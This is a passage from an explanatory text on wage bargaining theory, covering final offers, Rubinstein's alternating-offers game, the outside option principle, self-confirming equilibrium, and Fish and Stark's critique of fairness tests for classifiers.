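Fish and Stark argue from this that no test of fairness which examines only the firm's rule can distinguish between the following two cases. In both, the firm's rule is to offer 0.9 to everyone. In the first, a candidate who correctly expects 1.7 elsewhere refuses and is no worse off. In the second, a candidate who wrongly believes that the market has nothing better accepts and ends with a negative payoff, an outcome that can persist as a self-confirming equilibrium.

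When *o(f)* and *o(x)* are equal, say at 1.6, the firm can offer the market wage of 1.6, which leaves both sides indifferent between signing and leaving. The firm does equally well by offering 1.2 and letting the candidate go. The theory therefore determines both payoffs but not whether the two work together. Unlike in the usual case, the candidate can also refuse when indifferent, because the firm loses nothing from a refusal and has no reason to make a slightly better offer.

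### Who makes the offer

When the candidate instead names the wage, the firm can only accept or reject it. The firm accepts any wage up to *o(f)*, so the candidate asks for *o(f)*, which is 1.9 in both examples, and takes the whole net surplus. The wage now moves one for one with the firm's outside option. The candidate's outside option does not affect the wage, but it determines how much of the candidate's payoff is a gain.

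Suppose instead that a coin toss decides who makes the only offer. The wage is equally likely to be *o(x)* or *o(f)*, so the expected wage is (*o(x)* + *o(f)*)/2, the same as under split-the-difference. *Wage Determination* (Kudoh 2025), a set of lecture slides on labour economics, uses this procedure as a strategic foundation for the Nash solution. If the coin is biased so that the candidate proposes with probability β, the expected wage equals the wage under the weighted Nash solution with a bargaining weight of β. The weight that Nash's other axioms left open can thus be read as the probability of making the offer. Kudoh calls this procedure Nash's demand game, but it differs from the game of that name described earlier, in which the two sides make demands simultaneously.

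| Rule | Wage in Example 1 | Wage in Example 2 | Rise in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm makes the offer | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Candidate makes the offer | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Fair coin chooses who offers | 1.3 or 1.9, average 1.6 | 1.7 or 1.9, average 1.8 | 0.2 on average |
| Any Nash equilibrium with agreement, firm offering | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.7 to 1.9 | not determined |

Nobody in Example 1 earns the average wage of 1.6 under the coin toss, and two identical candidates at identical firms can earn wages 0.6 apart. When the firm proposes, an improvement in the candidate's outside option raises the wage by the same amount, but when the candidate proposes, it doesn't change the wage. A researcher who found that wages rise on average by half of any improvement in outside options could not tell whether every pair splits the surplus equally or whether the firm dictates terms in half the pairs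 and the candidate in the other half. The spread of wages among similar workers would help distinguish the two cases.

The match between the coin toss and the Nash solution also depends on risk neutrality. If the candidate in Example 1 has the square-root utility used earlier, the two possible offers are still 1.3 and 1.9 and still average 1.6, but the Nash wage is about 1.58. That candidate would accept a certain wage of about 1.56 instead of the coin toss, and the firm would pay a certain wage of up to 1.6. Both would therefore prefer to agree on a wage between 1.56 and 1.6 before the toss.

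### Final offers in actual hiring

In ordinary hiring, a posted wage is the closest thing to a single final offer. Hall and Krueger (2010), in *Evidence on the Determinants of the Choice between Wage Posting and Wage Bargaining*, describe an employer who defines a job, commits to a wage and offers it to any suitable candidate on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. They say the key difference from bargaining is the employer's commitment not to consider a counter-offer. Union and government pay scales also present an individual applicant with a take-it-or-leave-it wage, even if a union bargained over the scale beforehand.

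The firm in Fish and Stark's game tailors its offer to each candidate, whereas a posted wage is the same for all, and this changes the prediction. Suppose a firm with *o(f)* = 1.9 has to post one wage for a mix of applicants, some like the candidate in Example 1 and the rest like the one in Example 2. If it posts 1.7, everyone accepts and it gets 0.3. If it posts 1.3, it gets 0.7 from the first kind of applicant, but the second kind refuses and it gets 0.1. Posting 1.3 pays better on average when more than a third of applicants are of the first kind.

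Either choice departs from the tailored wage. At 1.7, an applicant with an outside option of 1.3 gains 0.4 over the market, which a firm with all the bargaining power would keep if it could tailor the wage. At 1.3, applicants with better outside options turn down matches with a net surplus of 0.2. Hall and Krueger identify this loss of good matches as the employer's drawback of posting. An applicant's rival offer affects whether that applicant takes the job but doesn't change the posted wage.

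To pay each candidate exactly *o(x)*, a firm must know *o(x)* and refuse to negotiate. Many firms try to learn it. Almost all the German firms surveyed by Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, ask candidates for their salary expectations. Hall and Krueger doubt that employers in the American labour market do both. If every employer could, a worker's alternative would be another offer of the same kind, and pay would fall to the least that makes working worthwhile, which economists call the Diamond paradox. Hall and Krueger believe many workers earn well above that.

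Sometimes the worker makes the final offer. In *The Ultimatum Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a freelance filmmaker describes stating a fee that the producer can accept or reject. The filmmaker adds that people in a small industry often accept less, so the stated fee isn't always final.

The firm's position in the one-offer game depends on its offer being final. Suppose the firm in Example 1 offers 1.3 and the candidate replies that they would accept 1.5. Agreeing gives the firm 0.5 and going to the market gives it 0.1, so the firm will want to agree if it can. A fixed pay scale can prevent it from doing so. Hall and Krueger regard it as an open question whether an employer without such a constraint can credibly ignore a counter-offer.

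Allowing even one counter-offer can reverse the result. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, adds one to the ultimatum game and finds that the second player gets everything if neither side loses anything by waiting. In Example 1 the candidate would reject the firm's opening offer, ask for 1.9 and get it. Yet an onlooker might never see a counter-offer. Hall and Krueger note that when both sides are fully informed and can keep exchanging offers, the firm opens with a wage just high enough that the candidate gains nothing by countering, and the candidate accepts at once, as if the wage had been posted.

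## Alternating offers: when an outside option moves the wage

In a negotiation with a fixed last round, the predicted wage depends heavily on who makes the last offer. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) removed the last round, so the two sides can exchange offers for as long as they like, and their only pressure to agree is that delay leaves them worse off. Adding a right to leave for the market shows when a better outside option raises the wage and when it has no effect.

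### Rubinstein's game

The firm proposes a division of the unit surplus. The candidate either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-proposal one period later. The firm then accepts or refuses in the same way, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Earlier offers are not binding. If the parties never agree, both get zero. For now, neither can go to the market.

Both sides discount the future, so one unit of surplus agreed a period from now is worth δ units today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, each refusal delays agreement by a period and reduces its value today by a tenth. A few days' delay in a real salary negotiation would reduce it by far less, but a large loss makes the effects easier to see.

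Suppose that whoever proposes always keeps the same share, *x*, and offers the other side 1 − *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer next period and keeps *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The responder therefore accepts δ*x* or more, and the proposer has no reason to offer more than δ*x*. So

1 − *x* = δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps about 0.53 of the surplus and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ), about 0.47. If the firm proposes first, it offers a wage of about 1.47 and the candidate accepts at once. The candidate never makes a counter-offer, but the right to make one is worth about 0.47, because a final offer from the firm would leave the candidate with none of the surplus.

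This calculation assumes that the players keep repeating the same proposals. Rubinstein proved that the game has no other subgame-perfect equilibrium. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a shorter proof, which Rasmusen (2001), in notes on Rubinstein's paper, recommends as easier. As Binmore and colleagues present it in their 1989 survey, the proof compares the largest share *M* and the smallest share *m* that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. With equal discount factors, it has three steps:

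- A responder who refuses can hope for at most δ*M*, so the proposer can always secure 1 − δ*M*. Hence *m* ≥ 1 − δ*M*.
- A responder who refuses can count on at least δ*m*, so the proposer never gets more than 1 − δ*m*. Hence *M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*.
- Subtracting one from the other gives *M* − *m* ≤ δ(*M* − *m*). Since δ is less than 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

Games with a fixed last round lead to the same answer if that round is far enough away. With δ = 0.9 and the firm opening, the candidate's share is 0.90 if the rules allow two offers, 0.09 if they allow three, and 0.82 if they allow four. With about thirty offers, the share is between 0.45 and 0.50 whoever makes the last offer.

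The firm's remaining advantage from going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks. If a period lasts an hour instead of a week, δ is close to 1 and both shares are close to one half. If the parties differ in patience, their shares stay unequal even when offers are rapid. If the firm discounts the future at a rate ρ(f) and the candidate at a rate ρ(x), the candidate's share approaches ρ(f)/(ρ(f) + ρ(x)). A candidate who discounts twice as fast as the firm, perhaps because savings are running out, gets a third of the surplus and a wage of 1.33. Relative patience thus determines the bargaining weight β, which Nash's other axioms left open.

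The prediction of a single wage can fail when wages move in discrete steps or when three parties must agree. If wages move in steps of 0.01 and δ is above 0.99, every division of the surplus can be an equilibrium, whereas in the ultimatum game such steps changed the wage by one step at most. Binmore and colleagues still rely on Rubinstein's result because they judge that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than costs of delay. For three parties who must all agree, such as a candidate, a hiring manager and a finance department, Shaked found that every possible division can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one half.

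### Adding the right to leave

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton added outside options to this game. In their version, a player who has just refused an offer can leave instead of making a counter-offer. If either player leaves, the candidate gets *a* and the firm gets *b*, both discounted for the time already spent.

Binmore and colleagues state the result for players who value shares of the surplus in proportion to their size and have the same δ. It requires that

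*a* + *b* < 2δ/(1 + δ),

which is the same as a net surplus above (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.05, so Example 1, with a net surplus of 0.6, and Example 2, with 0.2, both qualify. The game then has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and neither side leaves in it. When the firm proposes first, the candidate's share is

- δ/(1 + δ) if neither outside option is worth more than δ/(1 + δ), just as if there were no market
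- *a* if the candidate's outside option is worth more than δ/(1 + δ)
- δ(1 − *b*) if the firm's outside option is worth more than δ/(1 + δ).

In Example 1, a candidate who refuses the firm's offer can leave for the market's offer of 0.3 or make a counter-offer that will bring 0.53 next period, worth 0.47 now. Since the counter-offer is worth more, the candidate would never carry out a threat to leave, and the firm can ignore it. The candidate gets 0.47 and the wage is about 1.47, the same as without a market.

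In Example 2 the market offers 0.70, so the candidate would leave if the firm offered 0.47. The firm has to offer 0.70, for a wage of 1.70. The candidate can't use the same outside option to get more. After refusing 0.70, the candidate could ask for 0.73 next period, because the firm would accept 0.27 then instead of waiting another period for 0.30. But 0.73 next period is worth only 0.66 now, which is less than the 0.70 the firm already offered.

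*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) states the general rule that an outside option changes the usual division only if it is binding, and a player who gains from it gets exactly its value. With δ = 0.9, the wage stays the same until the candidate's outside option exceeds 0.47, and then rises by as much as the option does.

As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and the candidate's share becomes the middle value of *a*, 1/2 and 1 − *b*. The wage is then the middle value of *o(x)*, 1.5 and *o(f)*, which is 1.5 in Example 1 and 1.7 in Example 2. If the candidate had an outside option of 1.1 and the firm could replace the candidate for 1.4, the wage would be 1.4, because the firm would hire from the market rather than pay more. When the parties differ in patience, the candidate's share from Rubinstein's game replaces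 1/2.

The wage is 1.5 as long as endless talks are equally bad for both sides, even if their payoff isn't zero. If endless talks left both needs unmet, at a payoff of −1 each on Fish and Stark's scale, an even split of the total gain of 3 would add 1.5 to each side's payoff, bringing it again to 0.5.

Even an outside option worth nothing can matter when delay has a fixed cost. In one of Rubinstein's examples, each side loses a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. If the firm opens and its cost per round is lower than the candidate's, it gets the whole surplus. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the candidate's cost for one round. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) shows that with such costs a party can end up worse off in equilibrium than with no deal. A buyer, for instance, can pay more than the good is worth to them. Letting each party leave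 after refusing an offer generally removes this trap.

### How the wage responds under the two rules

Split-the-difference and the outside option principle predict different wages from the same market figures. In the table below, offers are rapid, the parties are equally patient and the firm's outside option is worth 0.1, as in both examples.

| Candidate's payoff from the market, *a* | Wage under the outside option principle | Wage under split-the-difference |
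|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 (Example 1) | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 0.7 (Example 2) | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

Between Example 1 and Example 2, the wage rises by 0.2 under both rules. Under split-the-difference, it rises by half of each improvement in the outside option. Under the outside option principle, the first half of the improvement adds nothing and the second half raises the wage one for one. A researcher who observed only the two end points couldn't tell the rules apart, so smaller changes in outside options are more informative, especially when those options are poor.

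The rules also treat the firm's alternatives differently. If replacing the candidate in Example 1 cost 1.7 instead of 1.9, split-the-difference would lower the wage from 1.6 to 1.5. Under the outside option principle, the wage would stay at 1.5 until the firm could find a replacement for less than 1.5.

### Delay or breakdown

Alternating offers can also support split-the-difference, but the parties need a different reason to agree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky compared two versions of the game in 1986. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient. In the other, they don't mind delay, but each refusal carries a risk that an outside event will end the talks. Each version has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. The two solutions can have different disagreement points.

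To see how the risk of breakdown works, suppose each refusal carries a probability *p* that the talks collapse and both sides have to go to the market. Let *s* be the candidate's share when the firm proposes and *t* the candidate's share when the candidate proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and refusing:

- candidate: *s* = (1 − *p*)*t* + *pa*
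- firm: 1 − *t* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) + *pb*

Solving the two equations gives

*s* = ((1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) + *a*)/(2 − *p*),

which matches the formula for risk-neutral players in Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, the graduate lectures that also contain the game with one counter-offer. If *p* is 0.1 and the firm proposes first, the candidate gets 0.58 in Example 1 and 0.79 in Example 2. As *p* approaches zero, the shares approach 0.6 and 0.8, exactly the split-the-difference shares.

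The candidate in Example 1 would not choose to leave for 0.3 in either version. When there is a risk of breakdown, the candidate may still end up with 0.3, so any increase in that value makes refusing an offer less risky and raises the wage. When leaving is voluntary, a candidate who refuses an offer chooses the better of leaving and continuing to bargain, so increasing the value of leaving doesn't affect the wage as long as continuing is better.

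Risk aversion also works differently in the two versions. In the breakdown version, the utilities describe attitudes to gambles, so a risk-averse candidate gets a lower wage, as in Nash's theory. In the delay version, they describe how the parties trade money against time. The candidate faces no gamble, and impatience lowers the wage instead.

A negotiation can involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. Suppose the talks collapse at rate λ and both sides discount at the same rate ρ. Binmore and colleagues show that, as the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the disagreement point becomes the pair of breakdown payoffs multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ). They assume that a breakdown leaves the parties worse off than choosing to leave would, which is plausible for a candidate who has to return to the market without notice. For simplicity, the next table gives breakdown and voluntary exit the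 same payoffs.

| Reason to agree | Disagreement point in Example 1 (candidate, firm) | Wage in Example 1 | Wage in Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience only | 0, 0 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Both, with λ = ρ | 0.15, 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Risk of breakdown only | 0.3, 0.1 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

In the middle row, the Nash solution would give the candidate only 0.65 in Example 2. The candidate could leave for 0.7, so the firm has to match that.

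A modeller can therefore choose the disagreement point by asking what the parties would lose by refusing today's offer. If they would lose only time, the disagreement point is what each side gets while the talks continue. For wage talks during a strike, Binmore and colleagues use the two sides' incomes during the strike. If the parties would risk losing the deal, the disagreement point is what each would get after a breakdown. In both cases, an outside option that a party can freely take affects the wage only by setting a limit on it.

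Under this test, two candidates whose outside options have the same value can get different wages. Suppose the 0.3 in Example 1 is the value of the candidate's current job, which keeps paying during the talks, and the firm gets nothing until it fills the post. Even with no risk of breakdown, the candidate's disagreement payoff is 0.3, and the wage is 1.65. If the 0.3 is instead a rival offer to an unemployed candidate, it pays nothing during the talks, and the wage is 1.5.

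In ordinary hiring, even a small risk of breakdown may outweigh impatience. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a week's delay reduces the value of an agreement by only about 0.1%. If the vacancy also has a 1% chance of disappearing each week, λ/(λ + ρ) is about 0.91, and the wage rises by about 0.46 for each unit increase in the candidate's market payoff, close to the half unit under split-the-difference. Fixed costs of waiting, such as lost output, change the level of the wage but not how much it rises with the market payoff.

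### Who may leave, and when

The outside option principle also depends on when a party can leave. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's game, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues think this captures the essence of face-to-face bargaining. In *Opting Out*, Shaked calls markets of this kind bazaars and contrasts them with "hi tech" markets, in which traders quickly make binding deals over the telephone. There, a party can make an offer and threaten to leave if the other side refuses it. The other side believes this threat in some equilibria but not in others.

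Chen, Ko and Li (2018), in *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, explain how such a threat can become credible and then lose its force. In their model, a worker with an outside offer renegotiates with a current employer and may leave after either side's refusal. The same reasoning applies to Example 2 with δ = 0.9, working backwards one period at a time:

1. Suppose the candidate is making a demand and expects the firm to offer 0.70 next period if it refuses. That offer is worth only 0.63 now, so the candidate would leave for 0.70. The firm would then get 0.1 from the market, so it accepts a demand of 0.90.
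2. In the period before, the firm makes the offer. The candidate can refuse and get 0.90 next period, so the firm has to offer 0.81.
3. In the period before that, the candidate makes a demand. If the firm refuses, waiting for 0.81 is worth 0.73 to the candidate, more than leaving. The threat to leave is now empty, and the candidate can get only 0.83.
4. One period earlier still, the firm has to offer 0.75. An offer of 0.75 next period is worth 0.67 now, less than the market's 0.70, so in the period before this one the threat to leave is credible again. The candidate can then demand 0.90, and the cycle repeats.

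The parties can begin at different points in this cycle, so a firm that opens the negotiation might have to offer 0.75 in one equilibrium and 0.81 in another. Under the original exit rule it would offer 0.70. Chen and colleagues find that when the parties are patient enough, the wage can be anything from the outside offer up to the level that gives the worker the entire net surplus. The worker may also leave in equilibrium, which never happens under the original rule. In Example 1, the original equilibrium remains an equilibrium despite the additional right to leave, because after the firm refuses, the candidate can wait for 0.47, which is worth 0.43 now, more than the market's 0.3.

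The outcome is even less certain when both sides can leave after any refusal. Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, find a continuum of equilibrium outcomes even when leaving gives both players zero, and some of those outcomes involve long delays. This can happen because a party who expects to get nothing by staying loses nothing by leaving. Different expectations about which side would get nothing can then support different agreements.

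The chance to leave may come at unpredictable times, as when a candidate is waiting for another employer to decide. Ponsati and Sákovics (2001) study this case in *Randomly available outside options in bargaining* and again find a continuum of outcomes when the outside options have intermediate value. When the options are very valuable, the parties may delay agreement to wait for a chance to take them. Such delay can be efficient, unlike delay caused by threats.

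The exit rules also affect who has the advantage. Sloof (2005) notes in *Opting Out*, which takes up Shaked's distinction, that if the proposer can leave after a refusal, the responder's threat to delay agreement is effectively empty. In theory, whoever makes the first offer then gets a significantly larger share. Hiring often resembles this case, since a firm can withdraw its offer when a candidate declines it, and a candidate can take another job at any time. The middle-value rule is therefore less reliable for such negotiations than for those in which each side always hears one more offer.

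Binmore and colleagues called for more research on this point. They found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, although with a bargaining model that was not strictly comparable.

### Holding out for a better wage

The choice of disagreement point affects how much unemployment varies in a job-search model. In the standard model of Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, the worker's disagreement payoff is the value of returning to unemployment, which depends largely on wages at other firms. When productivity falls across the economy, the value of unemployment falls too, and the bargained wage falls almost as much as productivity. Hall and Milgrom (2005), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, put the fall in the wage at 97% of the fall in productivity. Employers then have nearly as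 much reason to hire as before, so unemployment varies much less in the model than in the data.

Hall and Milgrom argue that the model relies on a threat to leave that nobody would carry out. Finding a suitable worker or job takes effort, so once the two sides have met, they have a surplus to share. A party who dislikes an offer does better by making a counter-offer than by leaving. The credible threat is to hold out, and the wage depends on how much each side loses by holding out.

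Hall and Milgrom use the example of bargaining between General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The union builds up strike funds and the company builds up inventories because both expect the wage to depend on which side can better withstand a stoppage. Neither side seriously considers ending the relationship for good. In their model, a law that made it more expensive for the company to dismiss its workforce during a stoppage would not change the wage.

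In the 2005 version of their model, the worker receives a steady payoff while the talks continue and the employer pays a steady cost, such as managers' time. As offers become rapid, the only change from the standard wage equation is in one term:

- standard model: *W* = (*Z* + *U* − *V*)/2
- delay model: *W* = (*Z* + Θ + Γ − *V*)/2

All the terms are present values. *W* is the wage, *Z* is what the worker produces in the job, *U* is the value of being unemployed and *V* is the value of the worker's career after this job ends. Θ is what the worker would get by holding out forever, and Γ is what that would cost the employer. For a single match measured in surplus units, the candidate's share is half the sum of 1, the candidate's payoff from delay and the firm's cost of delay. If the payoff is 0.1 and the cost is 0.2, the share is 0.65. The wage in Example 1 is then 1.65, and it would stay there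 if the candidate's outside option improved from 0.3 to 0.6.

Unemployment benefits can still raise the wage in this model if the worker receives them while holding out, whereas a better chance of finding another job does not. The Austrian benefit reforms discussed later therefore affect payoffs during delay as well as outside options. A lasting improvement in the job market can lower the wage, because it raises *V* and the worker then loses more by holding out and postponing the rest of their career. Hall and Milgrom set this effect aside by studying downturns too short to affect *V*.

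Two extensions in the 2005 paper make wages respond more to market conditions and unemployment respond less to productivity. In one, several applicants may find the same vacancy at once, and competition between them pushes the wage down to the least they will accept. In the other, the talks may end because the worker finds another job.

In a later version of the paper, Hall and Milgrom (2007) include a probability that the job disappears during the talks. If the job were certain to disappear after a refusal, the threats would be the same as in the standard model. Hall and Milgrom describe the risk of losing the job as a secondary influence on the wage, but its importance depends on how long market conditions last. According to their wage equation, a permanent change in the value of unemployment affects the wage about *q*/(*q* + *r*) times as much as in the standard model, where *q* is the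 chance that the job disappears and *r* is the interest rate, both per period. With a 5% chance per month and interest of 5% a year, the effect is more than 90% as large as in the standard model. A temporary downturn matters less, because the market may have recovered by the time the job disappears.

The model also assumes that employers can't commit to ignoring counter-offers. Hall and Milgrom believe take-it-or-leave-it offers fail to describe much of the labour market, but they add that hardly any research had examined this. They offer no direct evidence that wages are slow to respond to market conditions, and judge the model by how well it reproduces the response of unemployment to productivity. Their car-industry example fits the theory better than an individual hire does, because each day of a strike is expensive for both sides, whereas a few days of salary negotiation cost little and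 the firm may have another applicant.

### A case for outside options as threat points

Skillman (2022), in *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis*, defends the practice that Hall and Milgrom criticise, but on different grounds. Skillman accepts that neither of the two established strategic foundations justifies using individual outside options as the disagreement point. In the delay version, the disagreement payoffs are what each side receives while bargaining continues. In the breakdown version, they follow from an event that neither side chooses. Yet workers and employers in most labour markets do have outside options, and economists routinely use them as the disagreement point.

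Skillman's alternative models the whole market instead of a single negotiation. Skillman (2020), an earlier working paper, adapts a model by Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in which people are matched in sequence and bargain with their partners. The paper considers a steady state, in which market conditions stay the same over time and the market itself determines the outside options. The weighted Nash solution correctly describes the bargaining outcome under these conditions.

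In the 2020 version of this model, the bargaining weights depend on each side's probability of finding a match. In the 2022 article, they depend on outside market conditions only when one side's prospects of a match are relatively high. A better job market could then affect a worker's wage through both the outside option and the bargaining weight, so a researcher who held the weight constant would misjudge the total effect.

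Skillman's argument supports using outside options as threat points when parties who fail to reach a deal return to a market where other pairs bargain in the same way. It gives less support in Fish and Stark's setting, where the market's figures are fixed in advance and don't depend on any bargaining.

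## When the outside option is misjudged or private

The wage calculations so far assume that both sides know *o(x)* and *o(f)*. In practice, candidates often have only a rough idea of what other employers would pay them, and a firm rarely sees a candidate's other offers. A candidate who underestimates the market may accept a poor offer and never find out. Even one who knows the market well may be unable to use that knowledge, because the firm has no reason to believe a claim it can't check.

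### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

In a Nash equilibrium, players hold correct beliefs even about parts of the game that play never reaches. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, proposed a weaker concept with two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others.
- Those beliefs are correct wherever play actually goes.

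Players may have wrong beliefs about situations that never arise in play, and different players may be wrong in different ways. People who play the same game many times learn from what others do, but they don't see what others would have done in those situations. A candidate who has accepted every offer so far has no experience of what follows a refusal.

Fish and Stark apply this concept to their hiring game. In their notation, a subscript shows who holds a belief. The firm believes that the candidate's outside option is *o_f(x)* and that its own is *o_f(f)*, while the candidate believes that the candidate's outside option is *o_x(x)*. Their Proposition 3.1 needs two conditions:

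- *o_f(f)* ≥ *o_f(x)*, so the firm believes the match is worth making.
- *o_f(x)* ≥ *o_x(x)*, so the firm rates the candidate's prospects at least as highly as the candidate does.

There is then a self-confirming equilibrium in which the firm offers *o_f(x)* and the candidate accepts. The proof has three steps:

1. The candidate expects *o_x(x)* from the market. The offer is at least as good, so accepting is a best response.
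2. The firm believes the candidate will refuse anything below *o_f(x)*. It expects a lower offer to send it to the market, where it would pay *o_f(f)*, and a higher offer would only cost it more. Offering *o_f(x)* is therefore a best response.
3. Play consists of the offer and the acceptance, and each side predicted the other's move correctly. The market never moves, so nothing contradicts either side's beliefs about it.

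The proof does not use the true values of *o(x)* and *o(f)*. Any wage from 0 to 3 can therefore be a self-confirming outcome, whatever the market would have paid, if both sides believe *o(x)* equals that wage and the firm believes its own outside option is 3. In Example 1, by comparison, wages in Nash equilibria with agreement range only from 1.3 to 1.9.

In Example 2, the market would pay the candidate 1.7. Suppose both sides believe it would pay only 0.8. The firm offers 0.8 and the candidate accepts. The candidate gets a payoff of −0.2 instead of the 0.7 available elsewhere, and the firm gets 1.2 instead of the 0.3 it would get by offering 1.7. The mistake moves 0.9 from the candidate to the firm without destroying any surplus. If the market improved further and neither side noticed, the wage would stay at 0.8.

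The equilibrium is still self-confirming if only the candidate is mistaken. A firm that knows the market pays 1.7 and that the candidate would accept 0.8 still offers 0.8.

### How much a mistaken belief costs

The same mistake affects the wage differently under the other theories of bargaining. In the table below, both sides are either right about the candidate's outside option or believe it is 0.8. The last row assumes rapid offers and equally patient sides.

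| Theory | Example 1, correct beliefs | Example 1, belief of 0.8 | Example 2, correct beliefs | Example 2, belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm makes one final offer | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Split-the-difference | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| Outside option principle | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.50 |

If the firm makes a final offer, the wage falls by the full amount of the candidate's error. Under split-the-difference, it falls by half that amount. Under the outside option principle, the error does not affect the wage in Example 1, where the candidate had no credible threat to leave anyway, but lowers it by 0.2 in Example 2. Candidates who misjudge the market therefore stand to lose the most when the firm refuses to negotiate. In every case the parties agree at once, and neither learns what the market would have paid.

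Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the candidate in Example 2 believes the market would pay 2.0, while the firm correctly believes it would pay 1.7. The firm offers 1.7, the candidate refuses, and the market then pays 1.7. The candidate loses nothing and learns what the market pays, but the firm gets 0.1 instead of 0.3. A firm that overestimates a candidate's prospects may never discover its mistake. If the firm in Example 1 believes the candidate could get 1.6 elsewhere, it pays 1.6 and doesn't learn that 1.3 would have been enough.

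Mistakes that lead to agreement can therefore last, while those that lead to a refusal tend to get corrected. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, draw a similar distinction for economic policy. A government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief soon sees the results, but if a false belief leads it to reject a good policy, it produces no evidence against that belief.

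### What would correct the belief

The most direct remedy is for the candidate to refuse an offer and find out what the market pays. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the candidate will negotiate again. Suppose the firm offers 0.85, and the candidate thinks the market pays 1.7 with 10% probability and 0.7 with 90% probability. The average is 0.8, so a candidate who will negotiate only once accepts, because refusing would lose 0.05 on average.

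If the same candidate expects a second negotiation on the same terms, refusing now has a 10% chance of revealing a wage that is 0.85 higher. That chance is worth an expected 0.085 in the second negotiation, so the experiment is worthwhile if the candidate values a unit of payoff then at more than about 0.59 units today. Fudenberg and Levine report more generally that very impatient players don't experiment, and their mistakes can last indefinitely. Patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from normal play, such as the market's terms after one refusal in the hiring game, but false beliefs about more remote events can survive.

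A candidate could also work out the market wage by reasoning. In Fudenberg and Levine's account, some self-confirming equilibria disappear if players know each other's payoffs, because they can then deduce how others would respond to a move nobody has tried. A candidate who knew what other employers gain from a hire could infer that some of them would pay more than 0.8. Fish and Stark's market has no payoffs, so their candidate can't make this inference.

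Information from outside the game is probably the most realistic remedy. In Example 2, the candidate would pay up to 0.9 to learn the true figure before the firm commits to an offer, provided the firm learned it too. The firm would then lose the same amount, so it has no reason to volunteer the figure. If only the candidate learned the figure, the firm would still offer 0.8, the candidate would leave for 1.7, and the two sides would lose the net surplus of 0.2.

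Self-confirming equilibrium may not fit Fish and Stark's game, because the two players play it only once and the case for the concept assumes repeated play, in which people have learned what normally happens. It fits a one-off negotiation best if many similar candidates face similar firms and those who try the market don't tell the others what they found. Fish and Stark suggest another way for a belief about a candidate's alternatives to last. If every firm thinks that the candidate has no good alternatives, every firm makes a low offer and the belief comes true.

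### Equal offers and "blatant unfairness"

Fish and Stark developed this example to criticise the usual tests of fairness in machine learning. These tests apply to a classifier, which in their game is the firm's rule for turning a candidate's recorded features into an offer. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that equality is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another, and only secondarily about how much each receives. They compare two equally qualified candidates, one who gets a low wage because both the firm and the candidate believe the candidate has few options, and another who gets a high wage because both believe the candidate has many.

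They call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" to a player if that player gets a zero or negative payoff when another equilibrium would give both players positive payoffs. The wage of 0.8 in Example 2 is blatantly unfair to the candidate, who gets −0.2, because a wage of 1.5 could also be a self-confirming outcome and would give both sides positive payoffs.

Now suppose the firm offers everyone 0 and every candidate believes the market has nothing better. Each candidate then gets −1. Fish and Stark show that this classifier passes all of the following tests:

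- Statistical parity requires the same distribution of offers in every group.
- Equalized odds requires the same distribution of offers among equally qualified people in different groups.
- Sufficiency requires people who receive the same offer to be equally qualified on average, whatever their group.
- Individual fairness requires similar offers for similar people.
- Causal fairness requires that changing someone's group would not change their offer.

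The classifier also involves neither of the two kinds of discrimination economists usually study. The firm doesn't dislike any group, and it doesn't use group membership to predict productivity, since every candidate produces the same surplus. Fish and Stark acknowledge that the proof is not technically difficult. All these tests compare people with one another, so a rule that treats everyone equally badly passes them.

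Their own definition is weaker than this criticism. In the hiring game, a wage of 1.5 is always a self-confirming outcome, so there is always another equilibrium in which both sides do well. The second half of the definition therefore never rules anything out, and an outcome is blatantly unfair to the candidate whenever the candidate's payoff is zero or less. A minimum payoff would identify the same cases. Fish and Stark accept that their definition is compatible with using a minimum payoff, but they expect the two to differ in more complex settings, where people disagree about each other's interests.

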